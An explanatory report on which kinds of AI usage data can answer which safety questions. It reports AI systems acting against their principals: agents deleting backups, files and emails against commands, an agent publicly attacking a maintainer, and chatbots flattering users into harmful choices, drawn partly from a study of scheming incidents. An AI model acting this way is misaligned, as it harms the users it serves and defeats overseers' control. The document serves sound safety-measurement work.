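# Choosing usage data for AI safety research: which records can answer which questions

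## The six forms of usage data and the four kinds of safety question

Usage data are the records that people and programs leave behind when they use a deployed AI system. For example, a developer's servers may hold records of chatbot conversations and of sessions in which an AI agent (a system that can act through software, such as by running commands or sending email) works on a task. AI safety researchers use these records to learn which harms occur once a system is in public use, how common they are, and whether the system causes them. A few companies hold most of the records. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have released high-level anonymised statistics, but describes disclosure overall as limited.

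Developers also test their systems before release, with fixed sets of hard cases and with red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. These tests cover only the problems somebody thought to look for, as Tamkin, McCain and colleagues pointed out in *Clio* (2024). They also tend to examine a model by itself, but a released model usually works as part of a larger system of other models, data sources and software, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes.

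Test scores have no fixed relation to rates in ordinary use either. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports both test results and estimates from real use for one update. On a test of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult mental-health conversations, the share of responses that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines dropped from 73 to 8 percent, a reduction of almost 90 percent. In real conversations on the same subject, OpenAI estimated a reduction of 65 percent. The company warns that error rates on the test do not represent average traffic, because it chose examples that were likely to go wrong. It still runs the tests because such conversations are so rare that they are hard to measure reliably in real traffic.

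Tests can show even less about how people behave around a system. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median stretch of uninterrupted work in its coding agent, Claude Code, lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand ran past roughly 42 minutes. METR measured task difficulty and Anthropic measured elapsed time, and nobody could have derived Anthropic's figures from METR's estimate.

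### What the developer's log holds

In an invented example, a woman asks a chatbot why she sleeps badly. In her third message, she mentions that she stopped taking her antidepressant two weeks ago without telling her doctor. The chatbot congratulates her on listening to her body and suggests a cooler bedroom. The developer's log holds the text of both sides, the time of each message, a conversation number, her account, and the version of the model that answered. It can also be linked to other facts about the account. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used daily message counts for each user, the time of first use, country, subscription plan, and self-reported age in bands of five to seven years.

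The same night, an engineer at a small firm tells a coding agent to free up space on a server and sets it to proceed without asking. The agent makes fourteen tool calls (single actions that an agent takes through software). The ninth deletes a folder holding the firm's only backups.

Anthropic's monitoring guide for Claude Code describes the log of such a session. For each completed call, the log records the time, the session, the tool's name, whether the call succeeded, its duration in milliseconds, and whether a person or a standing setting approved it. The standard fields also include identifiers for the organisation and the user's account. By default, the exported log omits the text of the engineer's request and the details of each command. The deletion would therefore appear as a successful command approved by a setting, and would look much like the thirteen calls around it.

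### How the six forms come out of the log, or sit beside it

A raw transcript is the full text of a conversation or agent session, as the user and the system wrote it. Anyone reading the woman's transcript would see her remark about the antidepressant and the chatbot's reply, but not whether she had really stopped taking it or what she did the next day. Sometimes a reader can't even tell the purpose of a request from the text. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024) gives the example of an email asking for money owed, which could be used in a phishing scam or help someone through an awkward conversation about money.

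A classifier flag is a label that an automated system puts on a message, conversation or account when it appears to meet a written definition. If the developer has a classifier for "user describes stopping a prescribed medicine", the woman's whole exchange is recorded as a yes and adds one to the count. The record leaves out her wording, and it includes nothing about the chatbot's reply unless someone wrote a second definition to cover it. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) applied 25 classifiers for emotional cues to more than 3 million conversations and stored only the category labels.

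A cluster summary is a short machine-written description of a group of similar conversations. The developer releases it with the size of the group but without the conversations. Anthropic produces these summaries with a system called Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), in which a model answers one question, called a facet, about every conversation in a sample, and software then groups similar answers. If the facet is "What does the user want help with?", the woman's conversation would probably be grouped with hundreds of others under a title such as "Advice on sleeping better", with no mention of the antidepressant. A facet about medicines might have recorded it. The system also discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. Tamkin and colleagues accept that this makes the method useless for finding a single case of extreme misuse. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research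 groups study about 250,000 conversations each, but the researchers saw only the final categories and percentages, so they could not check whether a badly worded facet had put conversations in the wrong category.

Agent telemetry means logs of an agent's tool calls, run times, approvals and interruptions. How much of the engineer's session the logs show depends on whose product he used. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish. Other firms' software sends requests to Anthropic's models through the public API (a programming interface), and Anthropic has no reliable way to join those requests into sessions. If the engineer had used such software, the deletion would appear as one isolated call, and Anthropic might not know whether it happened on a working server or in an exercise. Several of the riskiest groups of actions in Anthropic's API data looked like security evaluations.

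The other two forms depend on people supplying information that the log never contained. In a survey-linked panel, researchers join consenting users' usage records to their answers to repeated questionnaires. If the woman had belonged to one, her record might show that her mood was low in September and lower in November. Phang and colleagues came close to this with ordinary ChatGPT users when they ran a single short survey and linked its 4,076 responses to internal user identifiers. In a separate 28-day study, they had participants fill in daily and weekly questionnaires. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) needed no help from the developer's researchers, because its 300 participants requested their own ChatGPT histories under European data-protection law, donated them, and answered a survey. Panels miss everyone who declines to join, and entry rules exclude more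 people. Karnam and colleagues required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which would exclude new users.

A user report is an account of a problem that a user chooses to submit or publish, such as a thumbs-down, a complaint, or an entry in an incident database. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) distinguishes third-party collections of real-world problems from schemes such as bug bounties, which invite people to hunt for specific flaws. The engineer would very likely report the lost backups, and he could include how the loss harmed the firm, which no log would show. The woman has no reason to report anything because she liked her answer.

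Some records are excluded before analysis begins. The main sample in Chatterji and colleagues left out users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, users who gave an age under 18, logged-out users, deleted conversations, and closed or banned accounts. If a user deletes a chat on Wednesday, a sample drawn on Thursday under the same rules will not include it.

The table compares the forms. A denominator is the total that a count is divided by, such as all conversations in the same week.

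| Form | Unit recorded | Is the wording visible? | Can one user be followed? | Is there a denominator? | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transcripts | Message, within a conversation or session | Yes | Only with a stable identifier | Yes, for a complete log or a random sample; otherwise only the collection itself | Developer; public collections; users, through their own exports |
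| Classifier-flag counts | Message, conversation or account | No | Inside the developer, yes; in published totals, no | Yes, if the developer gives the total classified | Developer |
| Cluster summaries | Group of conversations | No, only a description of the group | Not in released summaries | Yes, the conversations in the sample | Developer |
| Agent telemetry | Tool call, turn or session | Often not; Claude Code's exported logs omit it by default | Yes, within one product; usually not across API requests | Yes, all calls or sessions | Developer; customer organisations that export their own logs |
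| Survey-linked panels | Person, with dated records and answers | Depends on what members agreed to share | Yes | Yes, the panel's members | Research team, developer, or both |
| User reports | Report | Only what the reporter includes | Rarely | No | Developer; incident databases; public forums |

How a dataset identifies users matters more than the "yes" and "no" entries suggest. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free chatbot access. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) lists its metadata, which include the model, time, number of turns, language, moderation results and country. The only field for telling users apart is a scrambled form of the internet address, but people in an office may share one address, and one person may use several. For this reason, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) treats WildChat's user-level results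 with caution when comparing them with records from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which identifies users by account logins and cookies.

### Four kinds of question

Safety questions about usage differ in what would count as an answer. The aim of a discovery question is to find harms that nobody has yet defined or looked for. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a desktop computer, and recognised that it could not anticipate every risk. One discovery question was what harmful things people would do with the new ability.

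A prevalence question is about how common something is in a stated population and period, such as the share of ChatGPT's users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. OpenAI's initial estimate of that share, in October 2025, was around 0.07 percent.

Longitudinal questions are about how the same people or accounts change over time, for example whether people who turn to a chatbot for comfort do so more often after three months. Two snapshots of the whole user base cannot answer such a question, because the second may contain different people.

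A causal question asks what would have been different if the AI system or its use had been different. For example, does a more engaging voice make people emotionally dependent on a chatbot, or do people who are already prone to dependence talk to it more? Phang and colleagues found a small group of heavy users whose conversations contained more and more emotional cues, but could not tell from the records whether the model or events in the users' lives caused the increase.

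Readers can easily mistake an answer to one kind of question for an answer to another. For example, the 0.07 percent figure is an estimate of prevalence. It doesn't establish whether ChatGPT caused any of those symptoms, which OpenAI notes occur in every human society.

### Precision, recall, specificity and base rate

Anyone who counts cases using labels has to ask how often the labels are wrong. Suppose that in 100 of 100,000 conversations, the chatbot goes along with a user's decision to stop a prescribed medicine. The base rate is the true share of such conversations, here one in a thousand. If a classifier flags 80 of the 100 real cases, its recall, the share of real cases it flags, is 80 percent (medical researchers call this sensitivity). Its specificity is the share of conversations without this problem that it correctly leaves unflagged, here 99 percent.

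One percent of 99,900 harmless conversations is 999 false alarms, so the classifier flags 80 real cases and 999 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are real cases, is about 7 percent. OpenAI compares its own difficulty to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the classifier. If the same classifier, with the same recall and specificity, were used on a service for psychiatric patients where one conversation in ten is a real case, about 90 percent of its flags would be correct. Precision measured in one population is therefore a poor guide to precision in another.

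Classifiers make systematic errors. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged advice on job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, which lowers precision, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which lowers recall. Some of these errors reflect a developer's choice, because catching more real cases usually means accepting more false alarms.

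### What a question must fix before anyone chooses data

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that evaluators of deployed AI too often start with whatever data exist and only then ask what claims the data support. They recommend starting with the claim. For a safety question about usage, that means first specifying the population, the unit, the period, the definition of the harm, and the comparison.

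The population is the set of people or uses that the answer should cover. "AI users" is too broad, because usage differs between products. Chatterji and colleagues report that 4.2 percent of ChatGPT messages concern programming, compared with 33 percent of work-related conversations with Claude in an earlier study. Part of the gap exists because the earlier figure covers only work, and they believe part exists because the two products have different users. A rate of harmful coding advice measured on one product would be a poor guide to the rate on the other.

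The unit of analysis is what the researcher counts, such as a message, conversation, session, tool call or user. One dataset can have several units. Anthropic describes a collection of Claude Code records as about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, and a share of the sessions may differ from a share of the people. The unit also affects which activity gets the most weight. Anthropic drew its API sample from individual tool calls, so long jobs with many steps, especially software work, make up a larger share of the sample than of all jobs. Chatterji and colleagues handled a similar problem by drawing two samples from the same 130,000 or so users. One represents people in proportion to how much they write, and the other includes at most six messages from each person.

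The period is a day, a week, a year, or the time since a given release. Researchers should state it even when it seems obvious, because a regular chatbot user has more chances to encounter a harm over a year than in any one week.

The definition of the harm has to be specific enough that two people would sort the same cases in the same way. OpenAI's figures on suicide show how easily a definition can change. The company estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. The first figure counts users and the second counts messages under a wider definition, so dividing one by the other means very little. OpenAI adds that its estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods develop, so a rise between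 two reports could come from a new definition alone.

The last of the five is the comparison, which could be with an earlier model, a rival product, or people who do not use AI at all. Lin and colleagues use self-driving cars as their example. US regulators collect crash reports from operators, but the raw counts cannot rank firms by safety because a firm whose cars drive more miles has more chances to crash. One analysis of Waymo's cars improved on this by dividing crashes by the 7.14 million miles driven without a human at the wheel, then comparing that rate with a benchmark for human drivers. The result holds only if the roads and conditions match. Waymo also supplied the mileage and has a stake in the answer. AI developers are in the same position when they publish rates from their own logs.

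### Why a weekly share of users does not convert

The share of users who have a bad conversation in a given week does not determine the share of conversations that are bad. Suppose that 1,000 people use a chatbot in one week, and that 10 of them, or 1 percent, have at least one conversation in which it goes along with stopping a prescribed medicine. If everyone has ten conversations and each of the 10 affected people has a single bad one, then 10 of 10,000 conversations are bad, or 0.1 percent. If those 10 people instead have 100 conversations each, 60 of them bad, while the other 990 still have ten, then 600 of 10,900 conversations are bad, or about 5.5 percent.

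A weekly share of 1 percent doesn't determine the yearly share either. If the same 1,000 people come back every week and the same 10 encounter the harm, the yearly share is also 1 percent. If a different 10 encounter it each week, 520 of the 1,000 have done so after 52 weeks, or 52 percent. If every week brings 1,000 new users and 10 of them encounter the harm, the yearly share is 520 out of 52,000, or 1 percent.

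Heavy users of this sort do exist in real data. Karnam and colleagues report that WildChat users average 1.8 conversations and nearly 95 percent have only one, while the 300 people in their own study averaged 461. Harm-related signals can also be concentrated in a few users. Phang and colleagues found that, among roughly 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most rarely or never triggered a typical emotional-cue classifier, while a few triggered it in more than half their conversations.

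Published totals help only a little. In July 2025 ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, who sent 18 billion messages a week. Applying OpenAI's October estimates for possible psychosis or mania (0.07 percent of users and 0.01 percent of messages) to those totals gives about 490,000 people and 1.8 million messages, or a little under four messages per person. But the 0.01 percent is rounded and could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015 percent, so the average could be anywhere from about two messages to about six. The number of conversations those messages belong to remains unknown.

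## Starting from what users report

Studies of harm often begin because somebody noticed it. An engineer whose coding agent deletes the backups, for example, will notice quickly. He can press a thumbs-down button or file a bug report in the product, write to a regulator, submit the case to an incident database, look for other people with similar losses, or post the transcript on social media.

### Who reports, what they record and who can check it

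Giving feedback inside a product takes users the least effort. A rating is attached to the conversation it concerns, and a bug report usually adds a description of what went wrong. Only the developer can open the conversation and check it. Developers may also keep conversations with feedback longer than others. Anthropic does this with rated conversations, which is the only reason *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) could look back over a year of Claude use.

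In the United States, complaints about chatbots reach the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, either directly or through groups such as the Better Business Bureau. The FTC stores them in its Consumer Sentinel database and uses them to decide where to investigate, but doesn't respond to each one. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes about 200 complaints against AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which the outlet obtained through a public-records request. Officials had removed the names, and FedScoop could not verify the claims. Some people had confused xAI with cryptocurrency services. One parent, appalled by something ChatGPT wrote after their son's funeral, deleted every conversation and the app and kept only screenshots, so even OpenAI may now be unable to check that complaint.

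The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone and groups reports of the same incident under one number. Its site has a page for reviewing submissions and another for reports that may have problems. Incident databases rely heavily on news stories, so a reader can usually check the published source but not the conversation behind it.

Support groups for people harmed by chatbots hear from users and their relatives. Their records depend on the organisers, who can ask a member for the chat history but cannot make the developer hand over its own records, as a lawsuit can. In a complaint published by Tech Justice Law Project (2025), Allan Brooks alleges that ChatGPT served him well for nearly two years and then, in May 2025, drew him into delusions, although he had no history of mental illness. These are one side's claims, but the defendant can contest them with evidence. Another case against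 OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of using ChatGPT, according to the Center for Humane Technology, which advised his family's lawyers. The public knows how those conversations developed only because his family looked for the records and sued.

People who post transcripts publicly choose the excerpt and write the caption. Screenshots can also be faked. A share link is much better evidence because it opens the conversation on the developer's own site, but sessions with command-line agents often reach the public only as screenshots.

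### What a single report can establish

One well-documented case is enough to show that something happens. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes an AI agent that submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. When the library's volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The maintainer wrote his own account, and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which included nothing of the kind. Outsiders could therefore compare the agent's post with accounts from two people who had no reason to agree.

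A user's report can also cover events outside the conversation. One complaint that FedScoop obtained came from a person who had relied on OpenAI's model GPT-4o for emotional support. The user reported that when OpenAI withdrew the model, they shook uncontrollably, could not eat solid food, and had to have a psychiatrist adjust their medication. A researcher searching GPT-4o conversations for harmful replies would have missed this harm, because it began when the conversations stopped.

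Reports are much weaker evidence of why something happened. One complaint that FedScoop (2025) released alleges that ChatGPT produced threatening images, including an electric chair and a noose. Without the full transcript, nobody can tell what the user had typed beforehand. Reports about agents have a similar problem. A user told Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, and it deleted the entire contents of their drive. Shaffer Shane and colleagues include the case among the harms they found, but accept that losses like this may come from misunderstood instructions rather than from an agent pursuing its own goal.

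### How 3.4 million posts became 698 incidents

That study is the most systematic attempt so far to turn public posts into data. The researchers used posts on X (formerly Twitter) from October 2025 to March 2026 to study scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from those of the developer or user. They also counted related behaviour, such as openly disobeying an instruction.

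The researchers first collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a share link. They used a cheap language model to discard clearly irrelevant posts, with instructions to keep anything doubtful, and 183,420 remained. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read the text and images of those posts and scored the evidence from 0 to 9, with instructions to choose the lower score when uncertain between two. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more. After merging posts about the same event and removing experiments, the researchers had 698 incidents.

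Most of these incidents only just qualified. The model scored 516 of them at exactly 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. It scored 30 at 7 or above.

To test the scoring, the researchers compared the model's ratings of 52 posts with those of two experts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the experts agreed with each other at 0.70 and the model agreed with their consensus at 0.77. But the researchers had chosen the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, so these results don't show how many of the 698 are real. Outside that set, only about one screened post in 200 scored 5 or more, so if the model wrongly accepted even a small share of the screened posts, those errors could make up much of the final list.

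The monthly count rose from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. The researchers compared this with posts that passed the first screening, which rose by a factor of 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general, which rose by a factor of 1.3. More talk about AI therefore can't easily explain the whole increase, but more use of agents could. Several companies released more capable agents during those months, and if people ran five times as many agent sessions, incidents would rise fivefold with no change in how often an agent misbehaves. The researchers say they cannot separate these explanations because they have no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

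The work continues as the Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK government's AI Security Institute funds. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports that the project logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice June's total. If the project still counts cases as the paper did, July's total was similar to the 319 cases in the month ending on 12 March. The increase looks dramatic because the article compares July with June.

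### Why totals from reports are not rates

User reports don't show the total number of users or conversations, and they omit an unknown share of cases. Gizmodo's *'This Was Trauma by Simulation'* draws on complaints about ChatGPT that the outlet requested from the FTC. Dividing a few hundred such complaints by ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users would mostly measure how many people think of complaining to the FTC.

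Many people who encounter a problem don't report it, for reasons unrelated to its seriousness. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that professional developers may be bound by confidentiality, and that less technical users may not recognise odd behaviour as worth reporting. X also has a higher proportion of technology workers than the general public, so incidents with coding agents are more likely to be reported there than, say, bad advice from a health chatbot. Companies can see much more than users report. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour.

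The number of incidents in a list also depends on how much effort its compilers put into finding them. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). An earlier roundup by Atherton gives 108 for November to January, and the numbering implies 109 for the three months between. The increase doesn't necessarily reflect a surge in harm. At least 15 of the 148 titles concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. Other entries describe old incidents, such as a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021. Atherton warns against reading clusters of incidents as frequencies.

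The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger monitor built from news articles. In early December 2026 it listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. According to the monitor's page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news even though they seem to get more attention. Reporting a share is a real attempt to provide a denominator, but the denominator is news coverage, so the share could fall because journalists wrote more about AI company profits. Entries also differ in how many incidents they cover. When newspapers covered the Observatory's July figures, the monitor created a single entry for the story, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), although the Observatory had listed more than 300 separate incidents.

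### Harms that users rate highly

Sharma and colleagues studied "disempowerment potential" in conversations with Claude. A conversation has this potential if it could leave the user with false beliefs about reality, or if the user lets the AI make their moral judgments or make decisions that ought to reflect their own values. In severe cases, Claude might confirm a user's belief that they are the target of a government plot. The researchers estimated prevalence from a separate random sample, but used rated conversations to look for change over time.

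The researchers sampled more than 500,000 rated conversations from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, and had a model label each one. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 percent. The researchers do not attribute the rise to any single cause. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before June, so the new models might have caused it, but the increase built up over several months instead of appearing at once.

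One alternative is that different people, or people with different grievances, began to give feedback. Suppose that in late 2024 users rate 1,000 conversations in a month. In 600 of them, the user complains about a basic failure such as broken code. Of the other 400, 20 have disempowerment potential, which is 2 percent of the total. A year later the model writes better code, so users complain about basic failures in only 200 conversations, while the other 400 ratings are the same as before. Now 20 of 600 rated conversations have disempowerment potential, or 3.3 percent. The share has risen by two thirds even though the number of such conversations hasn't changed.

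Sharma and colleagues did test a related explanation, that people had started using Claude more for the subjects in which these conversations are common. They had, but the share also rose within those subjects. This weakens that explanation but doesn't rule out a change in who gives feedback. For example, if Claude made fewer factual errors about health, fewer users would leave ratings to complain about them, and other kinds of conversations would make up a larger share of the health ratings. Labels for user vulnerability also became more common. The researchers think it unlikely that people's lives became so much harder within a year, and suggest that users may have become more willing to confide in Claude or that more vulnerable users had begun to leave ratings.

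The ratings are more worrying. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than the average rated conversation. So did conversations in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values or adopted a moral judgment that was not theirs, and those conversations often contained signs of regret.

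This is to be expected when the harm consists partly of being told what one wants to hear. If the woman who stopped taking her antidepressant rates the conversation at all, she will give it a thumbs-up. A researcher who collects only complaints and thumbs-down ratings will miss her and will find mainly people who later realised that something had gone wrong. Sharma and colleagues could find satisfied users because they did their own labelling of the conversations, regardless of how users had rated them. Their data can't show how the same users would have rated a franker answer. Each rating also applies to a whole conversation, so a user may have liked some other part of it.

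### Estimating the unreported cases from two lists

When two lists record the same kind of case, their overlap can roughly indicate how many cases are missing from both. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that in one month a developer receives 40 reports of agents deleting files without permission, and that its own monitoring finds 200 such incidents. Ten incidents are on both lists. Monitoring therefore caught 10 of the 40 reported incidents, or a quarter. If it also caught a quarter of the unreported ones, then its 200 are a quarter of the total, and there were about 800 incidents in all:

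total ≈ (reported × found by monitoring) ÷ found in both = (40 × 200) ÷ 10 = 800

The two lists contain 230 different incidents, so about 570 are on neither. The estimate of 800 depends heavily on the small overlap: with 8 shared incidents it would be 1,000, and with 12 about 670. It also requires that both lists cover the same month and use the same definition, and that someone can recognise when the same incident appears on both. To turn this count into a rate, the developer would have to divide it by the number of agent sessions.

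The more serious problem is the assumption that monitoring is equally likely to catch reported and unreported incidents. Suppose there are actually 1,500 incidents, of which 100 are dramatic, such as a wiped drive, and 1,400 are quiet, such as a missing old draft. Users report 40 of the dramatic incidents and none of the quiet ones. Monitoring catches a quarter of the dramatic incidents (25, including 10 of the 40 reported) but only an eighth of the quiet ones (175). The developer again sees 40 reports, 200 incidents caught by monitoring and 10 in both, and again calculates a total of 800, little more than half the true number.

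The estimate is too low because every reported incident is dramatic, so the overlap measures only how well monitoring catches dramatic incidents. Estimating dramatic and quiet incidents separately would give the right total for the dramatic ones, but the formula can't estimate the quiet ones because none were reported. The estimate can also be too high, because the overlap will be too small if most reports come from customers whose software the developer can't monitor.

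Public lists have the same weakness. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of their 698 incidents, and with such a small overlap the formula would give a very large total. But the database relies on journalists, who read X, so an incident posted there can reach both lists. Both include what appears to be the same event from February 2026, in which an agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw kept deleting emails despite repeated commands to stop. The emails belonged to Meta's director of AI alignment, and an ordinary user with the same problem would have been much less likely to appear on either list.

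## Finding unexpected harms with summaries of similar conversations

Complaints do not reveal harms that users never notice, and a developer cannot write a classifier for a harm that nobody has thought of. A person can look for such harms by scanning summaries of groups of similar conversations for anything surprising. Anthropic built Anthropic Insights partly for this purpose. Tamkin and colleagues published most of the tool's prompts and settings in 2024, when it was still called Clio.

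### From conversations to named groups

Suppose the woman who stopped taking her antidepressant had been talking to Claude, and her conversation is in the sample. First, a model answers the researchers' facets about it. In the 2024 version, a small, cheap model called Claude 3 Haiku answered each open-ended facet in at most two sentences, with instructions to leave out names, places and other identifying details. For a facet about the user's overall request, it might write "get advice on sleeping better". Other facets have fixed options or numbers as answers, which software tallies. A few, such as the number of messages, don't need a model.

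The grouping uses only these answers, so no later step can recover a detail that they leave out, such as the antidepressant.

Next, an embedding model converts each open-ended answer into 768 numbers, called an embedding, that work like coordinates. Texts with similar meanings get nearby coordinates. For example, "get advice on sleeping better" would be close to "find a remedy for insomnia", although the two share no important words, and far from "fix a Python script".

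The k-means algorithm then divides the points into k groups. An analyst chooses k. The algorithm starts with k centres, assigns every answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Every answer goes into exactly one group, even if it fits none of them well. Anthropic uses a larger k, sometimes many thousands, for larger samples, but keeps the exact values secret because anyone who knew them could work out how much coordinated abuse would go unnoticed.

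A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, names each group. It reads 50 randomly chosen answers from inside the group and the 50 nearest answers outside it, then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words that distinguish the group from those outside answers. In a group of 1,000 conversations, the name is therefore based on only one in twenty of the group's answers. The model also arranges the groups under broader headings, so an analyst can start with a few dozen categories and move to the narrower groups within them.

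After software drops the groups that are too small, a model reads the remaining descriptions and removes any that contain private details. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that the whole process costs about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

### How accurate the 2024 system was

Tamkin and colleagues first had people check individual steps. Reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries, half chosen at random and half from conversations that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. They judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate. Most errors occurred in long conversations on several topics, where the model left out some of the user's requests and usually kept the more harmful ones. Keeping the more harmful requests helps a safety team, but it might not have helped the woman who mentioned her antidepressant in passing and asked only about sleep.

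Reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters. They found the titles accurate for 99 percent of the clusters made from random conversations and 96 percent of those made from flagged ones. On average, about 3 percent of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

To test the steps together, the researchers used conversations whose topics they already knew. They wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning. Claude then invented narrower subjects within each and wrote 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. The system summarised and clustered these without access to the categories, then matched its clusters to them. It placed 94 percent of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. On a second set, about subjects such as drug manufacturing and academic cheating, it placed 84 percent correctly. The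 researchers attribute the lower accuracy partly to Claude's tendency to avoid writing or describing such material, and partly to overlap between the categories.

These were good results for sorting conversations by subject. But each of the 20 categories contained almost 1,000 conversations on average, so the test is weak evidence of how well the system finds a pattern with 40 or 50 examples in a much larger sample. Claude also wrote the conversations to fit a chosen subject, whereas real users change subject during a conversation.

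### What the clusters revealed about misuse

The clearest successes were cases in which each conversation looked harmless on its own. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found a coordinated operation and removed it. In another cluster, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexual role-play. A third investigation began with suspicious traffic from several accounts, which turned out to be reselling access to Claude. Some of these operations varied their wording enough to escape a search for repeated text, but the system could still connect their conversations because it groups by meaning.

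Anthropic also used the system when it expected problems it could not predict. After releasing the Claude model that could operate a desktop computer, it clustered a large sample of conversations in which Claude was doing so, and used the results to adjust its safety measures and act against some accounts. Before the 2024 US elections, a model first selected conversations related to American politics or voting for the system to analyze. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic later removed was ordinary campaigning that its rules prohibit, such as writing campaign material.

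For this work, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and the check for private details, and lets a few authorised employees trace clusters back to accounts. Outside researchers can't see the unfiltered clusters or trace them to accounts. An outsider who saw only the description and size of the keyword cluster would probably conclude that many people use Claude for marketing.

Clusters can also expose errors in existing classifiers. A team that reviews only flagged conversations can find false alarms but not the cases its classifiers missed. Tamkin and colleagues clustered a random sample of 500,000 conversations and had a model score each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. For each cluster, they compared the average score with the share of conversations that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly rose together (correlation 0.71), so the researchers looked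 at the clusters where the scores and flags disagreed.

Clusters with many flags but low scores pointed to false alarms. Besides the job applications and Dungeons & Dragons creatures, these clusters included programming questions about networks and security, and conversations about choosing a profile picture. Clusters with high scores but few flags pointed to missed cases. For example, the classifiers had flagged only 31 percent of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

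The researchers treated the 1-to-5 scores as correct in this comparison, although a model had produced those too. On the 200 conversations that people also scored, the model's scores and the human scores had a correlation of 0.84. That is good enough to show where to look, but someone still has to read conversations from a disputed cluster to find out which system is wrong.

### How readers can misinterpret clusters

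Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (August 2026) contains the advice the company had given outside research groups on interpreting clusters. Its first warning is about facets that force an answer. If a facet is about the user's attitude to running, the model will assign an attitude to every conversation. It might infer that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is stationary.

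The same thing happens with harms, where it is harder to notice. Suppose researchers ask "What did the assistant do wrong?" about 1,000 conversations, of which 30 contain a real mistake. The model will name a fault in all 1,000, and the clusters will make it look as if the assistant fails every time. Anthropic withheld one facet from a group at Oxford because it strongly suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading descriptions. It advises researchers to offer the model an answer such as "nothing notable", or to run a separate classifier first and cluster only the conversations it flags. Offering that answer won't fully solve the problem, because Claude tends to name an issue, even a minor one, when asked about harms.

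Cluster names can exaggerate further. The naming instructions tell the model to assume neither good nor bad faith, but they also say that names clearly describing harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred". Anthropic accepted more false alarms in order to catch real harms. As a result, ordinary legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice", a correct answer without caveats may become "overconfidence", and agreement with the user may become "uncritical sycophancy". The last name would fairly describe the chatbot's reply to the woman, but the same cluster could contain hundreds of conversations in which Claude's agreement was harmless, such as agreeing that a sentence needed a comma.

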